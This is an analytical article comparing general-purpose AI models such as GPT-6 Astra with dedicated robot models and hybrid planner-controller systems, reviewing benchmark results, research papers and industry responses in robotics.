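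The random shift is revealing because it changes with every movement, so the model can't learn a fixed correction. It has to check where the gripper ended up and try again. In one such run, Astra wrote that the hand had turned correctly but "the position missed by 129 mm". In a run with reversed axes, it aimed for a pair of scissors, but the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table instead, and Astra wrote that it had forward and back the wrong way round. The software rejected its next target as unreachable. After several more corrections, Astra lifted the scissors on its 19th call.

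These runs suggest that Astra corrects itself from feedback, but they don't establish how. Astra had some indication that the axes were reversed, because the description of the move_eef call listed the permitted heights as −1.565 to −0.7 instead of 0.7 to 1.565. Some successes may also have come from repeated attempts or Astra's existing tolerance for odd images. The researchers didn't remove the record of earlier turns to see whether corrections depended on it, and they didn't put a robot model through the same interference. A VLA also sees new images after it moves, so it might recover as well.

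The scores are also very rough, with only eight attempts per condition. Three successes out of eight could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%, so there are too few attempts to tell whether random shifts are harder than reversed axes. Some failures may come more from the step budget than from confusion. With one camera, Astra spent 15 calls ruling out a toy quadcopter, a wrench and a tape measure before it found the corkscrew it was supposed to lift, and the attempt ended after 25 of its 100 calls. Given more steps on the same layout, it used the right arm as a moving camera, picked up the corkscrew with the left and finished in 38 calls.

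### Writing the program instead

In the second method, the model writes a control program for the robot instead of directing each movement itself. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Nvidia and four American universities, in which a general model writes this program in Python. (One of the contributors is Guanya Shi, who interpreted OpenAI's reorganisation for *Fortune*.) The program can call ready-made tools that locate objects, suggest grasps, plan paths and move the arm. In the main tests on tabletop tasks, the model writes and debugs one program per task. The finished program then runs on layouts that the model hasn't practised on, and the model's thinking time no longer limits the arm's speed.

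The debugging depends on records of every tool call, in which ASPIRE stores the inputs, the result and images from just before and after. In one household task, a simulated robot had to pick up a radio but kept failing to reach it. The records showed that the robot had located the radio correctly and that the path planner had then returned errors. The program was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the planner ruled out as a collision risk. The model left the vision and grasping code alone and added a routine that tried other directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio.

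ASPIRE then saves the repair in a skill library as a short note that describes the symptom, when the repair applies and how to carry it out. It adds the note only after a fresh copy of the model has independently repeated the success. If step-by-step repairs stop making progress, ASPIRE can write several programs, run them all and develop the best ones further, a procedure called evolutionary search.

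The library is useful on unfamiliar tasks. With an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE succeeded in about 5% of attempts at a set of long tasks with an empty library and no debugging. With notes from 90 shorter tasks, the rate was about 31%. The gain was very uneven, and the robot never managed to put a mug in a microwave. Some notes also carried over from simulation to real hardware with a different arm and different software. GPT-5.5's program for lifting a soda can worked in 13 of 20 attempts without the library and in 19 of 20 with it. With the library, the model also needed about a tenth as many tokens to reach its first success.

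### ASPIRE's scores with Astra

Jim Fan, who helps lead the project at Nvidia, said his team switched ASPIRE to Astra on the day of its release and had almost perfect scores by the next morning. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports scores of 99% on 80 tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Pro and 100% on selected tasks from two others, Robosuite and BEHAVIOR-1K.

In the paper, however, those scores belong to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Astra's were slightly lower. Astra reached 97.8% on 60 of the LIBERO-Pro tasks and 87.9% on the 20 longest, or about 95% on LIBERO-Pro overall. It also reached 99% on the seven Robosuite tasks and 96% on each of the two BEHAVIOR-1K tasks. The paper's task-by-task results are the better guide, although Nvidia's project page, *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, still says the team didn't evaluate Opus 5.5 on BEHAVIOR-1K.

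Even the corrected scores strongly support one part of OpenAI's argument, that a better general model can improve a robot's performance without anyone training a new robot model. On the 60 shorter tasks, replacing Opus 4.6 with Astra raised the success rate from 62% to 97.8%, with the same robot tools and without evolutionary search. Anthropic's next models brought a similar improvement.

But the scores are weaker evidence of how well Astra judges distance, because ASPIRE's tools locate the objects and plan the paths. The tasks also weren't new to the model, which ran its programs 7,905 times in the simulator across the 60 tasks, or about 130 times per task, at an estimated cost of $12.90 per task. Programs are also limited to a fixed set of tools, so if a task needs a kind of sensing or movement that the tools don't offer, a person has to add it.

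Within those limits, the better models found solutions of their own. One task was to put a book under a shelf, but the gap was too low for a hand holding the book upright. In the original demonstration, a person tilted the book and slid it in. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck. Astra's program rolled the book flat, let go and pushed it under, but this worked in only 22% of attempts. Opus 5.5's program, which knocked the book over without grasping it first, worked in 68%.

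### A Rubik's Cube and a piano

Lu's team also had Astra solve a Rubik's Cube on a real robot with two arms and soft grippers. This time the model chose each action itself, as in Zhang's harness, but it had more tools and wrote down what it learned as it went. Kociemba's algorithm chose the face rotations, as it did for OpenAI's robot hand in 2019.

Astra worked on the first cube for 51 minutes without solving it, then solved the second in 39 minutes and the third in 77. The third took longest because it needed 25 turns of a face, compared with five for the second. Time per turn fell from 17 minutes to about 8 and then 3, and the estimated cost per turn fell from $16.85 to $2.89. The 2019 hand needed an estimated 13,000 years of simulated practice, whereas Astra improved over three attempts with no change to its weights. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because turning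 a cube inside a single hand is harder than holding it between two grippers. A person also gave Astra some initial guidance and reset the scene between attempts.

The piano is a better test of speed. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write a program to control two simulated five-fingered hands at an 88-key piano. The program had to output 45 joint targets every 0.05 seconds, far faster than a large model could choose them one set at a time. Astra had the score, the positions of the keys and a tool that calculated finger positions from joint angles. It could practise without limit, but it was not allowed to train a neural network or use reinforcement learning.

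The researchers graded the playing with an F1 score, which combines the share of played notes that were correct with the share of the piece's notes that were played, and equals 1 for a perfect performance. After 33 tries and 34 minutes, Astra's program played a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with a score of 0.902. A recorded performance by a controller trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.886 in the same set-up. Joint angles are evidently much less of an obstacle when the model can write code to calculate them. But an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne was too hard, and Astra stopped at 0.599 after 150 tries.

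The program also generalized less well than its best score suggests. Without any changes, it scored 0.883 on "Twinkle" played about 18% faster and 0.903 on an unfamiliar C major scale. But it scored only 0.683 on "Twinkle" moved up two semitones and 0.556 on a D major scale, perhaps partly because both add black keys. Astra's fixed list of 161 hand positions, refined over many trials and then replayed without feedback, scored 0.920 on the two-handed piece. This works on a piano because the keys are always in the same place. A program that has to pick up a cup must first find it, so its accuracy is limited by its perception tools.

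## The case for models trained on robot data

The case for robot models is that a model can learn manual skills from recordings of physical work, and that a model designed for the purpose can act quickly enough to use them. Companies that build robot models don't dispute that Astra can find a cup and estimate where to put a gripper, but a hand also has to squeeze without crushing, push until something gives, and tighten its grip when an object starts to slip. People do these things without being able to explain how, so hardly anyone has written them down.

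### From picture captions to movements

Google DeepMind coined the name "vision-language-action model" in 2023 for its RT-2 system. The researchers started with models that could already describe pictures and answer questions about them. Those models output text, so the researchers wrote robot movements as text. They divided the range of each part of a movement, such as forward and back, into 256 steps. A whole movement became eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one for ending the task. If the hand could move at most 10 centimetres either way in one action, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres.

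The team then continued the training on a mixture of robot recordings and web images with text. Thirteen robots had collected the recordings in an office kitchen over 17 months. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. When a researcher asked for the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur.

RT-2 offers support for both sides of today's argument. General training helped it greatly with unfamiliar scenes, but the researchers acknowledged that it gave the robot no new movements. RT-2 could only apply the kinds of motion in its recordings to new things. It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran in the cloud and produced one to three actions per second. The models underneath RT-2 were far weaker than Astra, so this 2023 result can't establish that the limit on new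 movements still holds.

In October 2024 the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence introduced π0 ("pi-zero"), which is faster because it has only about 3.3 billion parameters and outputs 50 movements at a time. On a robot that takes 50 commands per second, those movements cover one second. The robot carries out the first 25, and π0 then computes another 50 from new images.

Most of π0 is a vision and language model that Google had already trained on images and text. Physical Intelligence added a much smaller network, the action expert, which computes movements from the robot's joint angles and the larger model's interpretation of the scene. The company trained the combined model on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven types of robot, then trained it further on selected recordings for hard jobs such as folding laundry.

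The action expert uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a sensible movement. It would be simpler to train the network to output the average of what people did in each situation, but that average can be dangerous. If half the demonstrators reached left around a kettle to get to the cup and half reached right, the average path runs into the kettle.

To see how flow matching avoids this, take a burst with only one number in it, and suppose a demonstrator moved the hand 4 centimetres to the right. During training, the software draws a random number, say −6, and picks a random point on the straight line from −6 to 4. Three tenths of the way along, that point is −3. The network receives the −3, the fraction 0.3, the camera images and the instruction, and has to output the distance and direction of the whole trip, which is +10. The software adjusts the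 weights to reduce the error, then repeats the exercise with other recordings and other random numbers. In symbols, training minimises

‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖², where x = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here A is the recorded burst, ε the random numbers, τ the fraction of the way along the line, o the observation with the instruction, and v the network's output.

A working robot has no recorded movement to aim for, so the software starts with random numbers. It gets a direction from the network, moves the numbers a tenth of the way, and repeats this until it has taken ten steps. In the one-number example, ten steps of +1 lead from −6 to 4. With the kettle in the way, some starting numbers lead to a path on the left, others to a path on the right, and few to one in the middle. The procedure is quick because only the small action expert runs ten times, while the larger model processes the images once per burst.

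π0 still can't catch a falling cup. If the cup slips just after a burst begins, it can fall about 1.2 metres in the half second before the model looks again. Figure's Helix, from February 2025, reacts faster because it has two networks running at different speeds. A model with 7 billion parameters looks at the scene seven to nine times per second, and a controller with 80 million parameters combines its output with fresh camera images to produce 200 commands per second. Both run on processors inside the robot, and Figure trained them together on about 500 hours of teleoperated demonstrations. Helix 02, announced in January 2026, added a third network that handles balance and coordination 1,000 times per second. This looks like the division between planner and controller, but the larger Helix network sends the smaller one a list of numbers instead of a sentence, and both learned from the same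 demonstrations.

### Models that predict the result

A vision-language-action model (VLA) estimates the probability of an action given the current image and the instruction, while a world action model (WAM) estimates the joint probability of the action and the later image given the same inputs.

WAMs are attractive in practice because they can learn from ordinary videos of people as well as from robots. Developers can use the videos to teach the model how scenes change, and a smaller set of robot recordings to teach it which commands cause those changes. But predicting images takes computing power, so many designs predict a compressed version of the scene.

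Nvidia released its newest WAM, GR00T 2, at the CoRL conference in November. It builds on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models for predicting physical scenes. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that GR00T 2's training data included 100,000 hours (more than 11 years) of first-person video of people using their hands.

In Nvidia's tests, GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of them. This is a generous standard, since a task that worked once in 20 tries would count. The results with demonstrations are more informative. The average success rate across the 50 tasks was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. This is a good argument for physical data, because a handful of examples made an unreliable robot fairly reliable. It also indicates that the general skill learned from video was not enough by itself.

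### What text and pictures leave out

Generalist, a start-up that trains robot models, makes perhaps the fullest argument for physical data in its January 2026 essay *The Dark Matter of Robotics*. The essay starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 about knowledge that people have but can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If nobody can describe a skill, a model trained on descriptions won't learn it. Generalist grants that language models have a kind of common sense about words and facts, and that this is enough to produce plans and code for robots.

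According to the essay, models trained on internet data lack experience of acting and feeling the result. Such data has "no proprioception, no intervention, no consequence" (proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are). A child pouring water feels the jug get lighter and the handle get slippery, and adjusts, but a photograph of the child contains none of this. Generalist compares learning from the internet to studying the driving manual without driving.

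The essay's second, more hopeful step is that enough recordings of physical interaction might produce physical common sense, as long as they preserve the quick corrections people make. Language models acquired their common sense in a similar way, from very large and varied datasets, without anyone programming it. Generalist reports that its robots have caught a slipping washer and nudged it into a tight slot, and have pushed a box of Tic Tacs away from the wall of a bin to make room for their fingers. It says this behaviour went a little beyond the recordings used to train the robots for those jobs.

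The argument explains well why contact is hard for a general model, but it doesn't show that training is the only remedy. Touch sensors can supply the missing sensations while the robot works. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Astra became much better at contact tasks once it received the forces as text. 虎嗅网 reports that a Tsinghua University team got further by giving Astra a few demonstrations and images from touch sensors. On the simulated UniVTAC tasks, its average success rate rose from 76.3% with vision alone to 93.8%, and its success rate for pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%. Astra's weights didn't change, so a model that learned mostly from text and pictures can gain at least some contact skills. But the demonstrations were themselves physical data, supplied at run time instead of during training.

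Timing is a separate problem. Chen Boyuan, who founded the robotics company 逆矩阵科技, says a 100-millisecond delay is unnoticeable in a chat window but can amount to three control cycles on a robot. When he used GPT-6 to pick up a cup with a gripper, it could take 40 minutes to an hour. He concludes that physical AI needs its own foundation model. His argument supports using a fast model, but not necessarily one trained on robot data from the start. A small and quick enough general model would largely resolve Chen's objection, but not Generalist's.

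Tedrake's point about factory floors, which O'Shei relays, is about who can get the data. A robot that sorts brackets in one plant encounters the same worn bins, oily surfaces and awkward lighting every day, and the developer can learn from its failures what to fix. Companies with more robots at work can record more of this data, so the first to deploy them could build a lead that OpenAI can't close with text from the web.

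The size of the lead depends on whether experience from one plant is useful in the next. If it isn't, each company has only local advantages. A general model could also use some local knowledge without retraining, as ASPIRE does when it saves a repair as a note. Such a note can record that a robot should approach a table from the other side, but it is much less clear how a note could convey the right pressure to apply to an oily bracket.

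### Half a million hours of human hands

Robot companies disagree about what good physical data looks like. Most physical data has come from teleoperation, which Generalist criticises almost as sharply as internet data. The operator sees the scene with a delay and feels little or nothing, so he plans each finger placement instead of reacting quickly. A model that imitates him learns to move slowly and stiffly. Speeding up the recording doesn't help much, because dropped objects then appear to fall faster than they really would.

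Generalist therefore gives people light handheld devices that let them work almost as they would with bare hands. People have used the devices to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures. The company used such data for GEN-1, which it announced in April 2026. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* puts the training data at more than 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, of movements captured from people. "Robot data" can therefore be a misleading name, because the largest collections consist of people's movements. Like robot recordings, they capture actions on real objects.

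Even this is little data by the standards of language models. The biggest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). If a model took 50 movements from every second of Generalist's data, it would have 90 billion movements, hundreds of times fewer than the number of tokens. A movement and a token aren't equivalent, and the images add a great deal of information, but the comparison explains why robotics companies are so preoccupied with data. The founders of Dexory, which makes a warehouse robot, told *Fortune* that physical AI was "a thousand percent" behind digital AI, and blamed a lack of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

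Generalist had so much of its own data that it decided it hardly needed to start from a general model. The company writes in *Going Beyond World Models & VLAs* that it trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. By contrast, about nine tenths of the parameters in Physical Intelligence's π0 came from an existing vision and language model. GEN-1 is therefore a purer test than π0 of whether physical skill comes from physical data.

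Generalist's GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GEN-0, and worked about three times as fast, according to Machine Heart. Generalist says this "crosses into production-level success rates", as quoted in Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). But these figures come from the company's own tests of what it calls simple physical tasks. At 99% per job, a robot has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 jobs in a row without a failure. Generalist is trying to master short tasks first, while others work on long tasks and gradually make them more reliable, according to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*.

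The follow-up, GEN-1.5, is supposed to need far fewer examples. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, says the model can learn an unfamiliar task from a few seconds of recorded movement, from one demonstration in a simulator, or by watching a person do the job in front of its cameras. Generalist calls this "physical prompting". If it works as described, robot models are acquiring in-context learning, which until recently was one of the main advantages of general models. However, an investor's account may be biased, and even if the model can learn some new tasks this way, we don't know how many it can learn or how reliably.

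### Google's robot models come from Gemini

Google DeepMind combines the two approaches by building its robot models on Gemini, its general-purpose model, and then using robot data to teach them to move. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models that Google released on 30 July. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that turns images and instructions into motor control for two-armed robots and whole humanoids. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") interprets the scene, talks to people, plans jobs lasting several minutes and checks progress. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without an internet connection. Developers can usually adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours with fewer than 200 examples.

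General models have an advantage in adapting to a new robot, since Astra can start with a written description of the arm and no examples. But the few hours of demonstrations that a dedicated robot model needs are little work for a company that plans to use the robot for years.

Google's results also show that robot data hasn't solved the problem of contact. With a two-fingered gripper, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 89.6% of attempts at a precise insertion task. With a five-fingered hand, it sealed a ziplock bag in only 40% of attempts, and its average success rate over five such tasks was in the mid-forties, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, which draws on Google's chart. Google acknowledges there that controlling several fingers "remains challenging". Its robots also move more slowly than it would like.

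Just over three months later, on 10 November, Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5. In tests on more than 200 real tasks, Google reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before and movements 20% to 30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three examples. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. 智东西 treats the 30% to 100% as relative gains, but the examples fit better if Google meant percentage points, because a relative gain can't raise a rate from zero.

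These numbers are relevant to OpenAI's prediction that separate robot models will fall behind. Google's robot model improved a great deal within a few months, though we can't tell how much of the improvement came from robot data and how much from a better Gemini. It still fails at sweeping about half the time.

Google's own models also provide some evidence for OpenAI's view. Google tested whether people could trick robot systems into unsafe actions with requests that looked harmless. Its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of the attempts, while the specialised ER 2 resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The newer general model was better at understanding a request than the model Google had built for robots. The test did not cover Argon's control of a robot arm, for which Google still uses a VLA.

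So Google and OpenAI may differ less in their approach to robots than in how they are organised. If OpenAI does train its core models on robot recordings, the main difference will be that Google makes a separate model for movement, while OpenAI hopes to use one model for everything.

### Robots at work

Advocates of robot models can point to robots doing paid or nearly paid work. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence described two trials of its π0.6 model with partner companies (summary: RoboHorizon, *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*). At Sea Breeze Cleaners, a laundry business, a robot from Weave Robotics ran autonomously 92% of the time. In a warehouse, a robot from Ultra Robotics packed 165 items per hour with little human help.

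The 92% is the share of time the laundry robot worked without a person's help. Over an eight-hour shift, the other 8% would come to about 38 minutes of help, which may be acceptable if one person can look after several robots. Neither the 92% nor the warehouse rate of 165 items per hour measures errors, such as mishandled garments or items put in the wrong package. The trials are still valuable because the robots had to deal with whatever items came in, at a usable speed.

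Google's trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from a bulk bin in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网 notes that this was a proof of concept and that Google hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The result also depended on an ER model, which kept track of the job while the VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands.

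One failure in 25 is a lot in a car factory. If a missing bracket stops the line, a person has to stand by, and the robot saves little labour. But if the robot can detect its mistake and try again, the same rate might be good enough.

GR00T 2 is at an earlier stage. Docca reports that Nexuni is testing it on laundry, Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses.

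All these successes come from jobs that the developers had chosen and prepared for. Robot models can be brittle outside them. 虎嗅网 writes that earlier VLAs might fail when somebody replaced a green cup with a red one. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a predecessor of π0.6, scored only 20.5% on the public benchmark MolmoSpaces. Multiverse Computing compressed π0.5 by 60%, and its version scored 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The compressed model also ran on a small onboard computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, where the original ran out of memory. This evidence strongly supports the claim that robot models can run on a robot's own computer, but its support for the claim that they cope with the unexpected is rather weak.

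### How rivals and investors responded to Astra

Before September, investors could value a robot-model company on the assumption that general models would never absorb its business, but Astra put that in doubt. One commentator wrote that the OpenAI of robotics would be OpenAI itself, not Physical Intelligence or its American rival Skild. 虎嗅网, which quotes the remark, also heard from someone in the industry that many founders were panicking.

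Funding for Chinese robotics companies fell in September, and investors began to ask whether a general model could replace the company they were considering. Astra does not account for the whole decline, because the market had already cooled in the third quarter, Chinese regulators had become stricter about stock-market listings of humanoid makers, and sales had not kept up with valuations.

Large deals continued elsewhere, but the timing of most of the evidence makes it hard to judge Astra's effect. 宋 lists several deals from the 166 days between Altman's announcement of OpenAI Robotics and the end of the team. The robot maker NEURA announced funding of up to $1.4 billion, and Figure agreed on a plan with the computing company Nscale to use up to 100,000 graphics processors to train its robot models. But more than half of those 166 days came before Astra's release, and both figures are maximums,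 so the actual amounts could be much smaller. Generalist raised its $400 million before Astra existed, as Toews announced for the lead investor in *Building the Intelligence Layer for the Physical World*. Lichtenberg reports nearly $12 billion for humanoid robots, but that figure covers all of 2026 and includes money for bodies as well as models.

The companies' own products are better evidence, though they don't prove much about the science. Google and Nvidia both released new robot models in November, two months after Astra, when they knew what it could do. But those models were in development long before Astra's release. Nvidia is also backing both approaches. It made GR00T 2, helped develop ASPIRE, and sells chips to everyone involved.

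Some robotics executives have narrowed their claims in response. Zhu Xing, chief executive of Ant Group's robotics company, calls GPT-6 a tool for faster research and says the real barrier to competitors is knowing how to collect and process data. Jia Peng, a cofounder of 至简动力, accepts that Astra has a general understanding of space and surroundings but thinks productive use is still three to five years away. Wang Yunbo of Shanghai Jiao Tong University concedes more, saying robots should now get their slow, planning "brain" from large language models because a VLA trained only on demonstrations is no longer the best choice for understanding and planning. Robot data would then be used to train movement (all three quoted by 虎嗅网).

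Others in the industry told 虎嗅网 that general models might overcome their weakness in manipulation once their developers had enough data about physical contact. That would hurt the robot-model companies, but the prediction supports their argument because it assumes that general models lack physical data. The makers of general models seem to be preparing for that possibility. ByteDance's model team has advertised dozens of robotics jobs, DeepSeek bought about 141 million yuan of shares in Unitree's stock-market listing, and the *Financial Times* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese maker of language models, are competing with Google DeepMind to build the "brain" for humanoid robots.

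## The case for pairing a general model with a trained controller

The middle position is to use each kind of model for what it does best. The general model plans and detects when something has gone wrong, while a smaller trained policy handles contact and fast movement.

This may be the most common view among roboticists. In the informal poll at the IROS conference, the largest group expected both general models and robot models to keep a role, according to Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

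### Choosing from a list of skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, an early system of this kind from Google. Its language model, PaLM, couldn't see the room. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, such a model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one. The researchers therefore restricted PaLM to skills that they had already trained the robot to perform, such as "pick up the sponge". They drew up a list of 551 and used the ones that worked best and were easiest to combine. For each skill, the software multiplied two probabilities:

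score = p(the skill is a useful next step, given the request) × p(the skill will succeed, given what the robot sees)

The first number was PaLM's estimate of how likely the skill's description was to be the next line of a plan. The second came from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the chance of success from the camera image. Suppose PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but the robot is facing an empty counter, so picking up a sponge has perhaps a 10% chance of success and finding one 90%. Multiplying gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The software adds that step to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

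The team tried 101 requests. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, PaLM chose a correct sequence 84% of the time and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the rates were 81% and 60%, so the new room hardly affected the planning but made the physical work much less reliable. Without the planner, a policy that received the whole request failed every time. A better planner also helped, since the robot completed only 61% of the tasks in the mock kitchen with FLAN, an older language model.

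But PaLM couldn't make up for the robot's weak skills. When the researchers added drawers, PaLM planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. Ahn and colleagues called the range and quality of the skills the main bottleneck. SayCan also had trouble reacting when a skill failed despite a high estimated chance of success. Today's general models can look at the result and write their own instructions, which helps more with reacting to failures than with weak skills.

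### Three ways to divide the work

Developers now combine the two models in three main ways, which differ in how closely the general model supervises the policy.

The general model can set subgoals. It sends the policy an instruction such as "move the plate to the left", waits until the policy finishes or a few seconds pass, then looks at the scene and gives the next instruction. This is closest to SayCan, but without the fixed list of skills.

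The general model can also take over between phases of a task. To put a cup on a shelf, for example, it uses ordinary path-planning software to move the open gripper to a point just above the cup. The policy grasps the cup, and the general model takes control again to carry it to the shelf.

In the closest form of supervision, the policy proposes the next few movements, and the general model accepts, edits or replaces them before the robot carries them out. Huxiu describes this as a co-pilot's role and says that, until the end of the summer, general models were better at it than at controlling robots directly.

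(The division can also run at other levels. At Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave language models several ways to control robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.)

The most careful study of subgoals is Google DeepMind's *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), which tested VLAs with and without a planner on a simulated two-armed robot. On long tasks, the VLA alone succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 41% with a simple planner and 67% with the best version. On short tasks, the simple planner made no difference. The best version had an unfair advantage because it received data from the simulator on which objects were touching. But a version built without this data for a real robot correctly placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on plates of matching colour, compared with nine for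 the simple planner and three for the VLA alone.

As a planner, the smallest model in Google's Gemini 2.5 family did about as well as the largest, as long as it could reason before answering. The policy's ability to follow varied instructions mattered much more than the planner's size. In a second set-up, the researchers trained a VLA further on a single instruction, and the combined system's success rate fell from 73% to 32%.

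This is some evidence against the expectation that better general models will automatically improve robots. Hu and colleagues suggest that their tasks may not have needed more knowledge than a small planner has, and that using an unfamiliar coffee machine might need more. Their planners were also much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so a large enough improvement in the planner could still matter.

### Reviewing the policy's actions

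In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the Joint Research Team compared subgoals, review and direct control on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The policy was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, further trained on RoboDojo. In two conditions, Astra also had notes and code it had prepared from the benchmark's demonstrations, a form of in-context learning.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Astra's tokens (millions) |
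|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 acts without review | 5.83% | 0.39 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.56 |
| Astra reviews each action | 23.61% | 7.66 |
| Astra reviews four actions at a time | 25.83% | 2.80 |
| Astra alone, with notes from demonstrations | 29.67% | 9.57 |
| Astra reviews two actions at a time, with notes | 54.17% | 19.34 |

The largest gain that the team attributes to review, from 5.83% to 25.83%, is the difference between two ways of pairing the same models, so it doesn't measure what pairing adds. The pairing with review is about 10 percentage points better than direct control, which uses nearly as many tokens, and about 19 points better than π0.5 alone.

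Subgoals helped in Google's study but not here. This may be because further training on RoboDojo made π0.5 less responsive to instructions in Astra's wording, as narrow training did in Google's second set-up. Review avoids that problem because Astra can correct a movement directly instead of giving π0.5 an instruction.

The bottom row is this experiment's best evidence for pairing. Review alone added about 10 points to direct control and the notes alone added 14, but together they added almost 39. However, the combination used more than seven times as many tokens as direct control, and the notes depended on demonstrations that may not exist for a new task in a real kitchen.

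### Galbot's results, domain by domain

The robot maker Galbot tested pairing on a wider range of tasks, all in simulation, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). In the tests in the table below, π0.5 proposed movements, which Astra could accept or replace. On RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks for a robot arm on wheels, Astra could also reword π0.5's instruction.

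| Test | Attempts per method | Astra with π0.5 | Astra alone | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 50 | 48% | 26% | 15.67% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 50 | 92% | 98% | 36% |
| RoboCasa365, 15 tasks | 75 | 38.7% | 33.3% | 22.7% |
| DexJoCo, disk stacking | 10 | 50% | not run | not run |

Pairing clearly helped on RoboDojo. Astra left 86% of the control steps as π0.5 proposed them, so correcting a small part of the movement was enough to improve the result greatly. On partial-credit scores, the pair beat direct control by 100 to 40 at folding clothes and by 64 to 12 at building a tower. Direct control was better at sorting objects into classes, which depends more on understanding than on handling. The comparison with π0.5 alone is less certain because Galbot calculated π0.5's score from published results instead of running the policy itself, and deliberately chose many tasks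 on which π0.5 had done badly.

On RoboLab, which mostly tests picking things up and putting them in the right place with one arm, direct control came out ahead by only three attempts. Still, the result shows that a trained policy doesn't automatically help. π0.5 had no training on RoboLab's tasks, and Galbot suggests that Astra may have wasted decisions correcting poor proposals.

On RoboCasa365, the pair completed 29 of 75 attempts (38.7%) and Astra alone completed 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The results were similarly split across tasks. On single-step tasks from π0.5's training, the pair and π0.5 alone both succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 28% for Astra alone. On longer tasks not in that training, Astra alone succeeded 56% of the time, the pair 36% and π0.5 only 4%. Astra's interventions could also do harm. π0.5 alone set up a mug at a coffee machine in three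 of five attempts, but both versions with Astra failed all five.

The case for trained policies is stronger for robot hands with several fingers. In the DexJoCo test, two robot hands had to move disks between pegs, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in five of ten attempts, but Galbot revised Astra's written guidance after every two attempts, so the 50% success rate doesn't describe one fixed system. A separate test compared the pair with each model alone on ten dexterous tasks, scored out of 100 with partial credit. The pair averaged 61.6, π0.5 alone 44.2 and Astra alone 16.6.

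Astra had the most trouble moving objects within the hand. Galbot compared Astra's direct control with policies trained by reinforcement learning for each task. The trained policy kept a rotating cylinder close to its target angle 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. With a rectangular block, Astra never lost its grip, but it turned the block too slowly and didn't release and reposition its fingers as the task required.

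### Walking under Astra's direction

Humanoids also need a lower level of control to keep the body upright whatever the hands are doing. Galbot tried having Astra design the motion itself. For every half second of walking, Astra had to produce 1,625 consistent numbers describing the body and its 29 joints, which a trained controller then tried to follow. Astra failed to reach the goal in all five attempts at an obstacle course, which a learned motion planner finished in 13 seconds.

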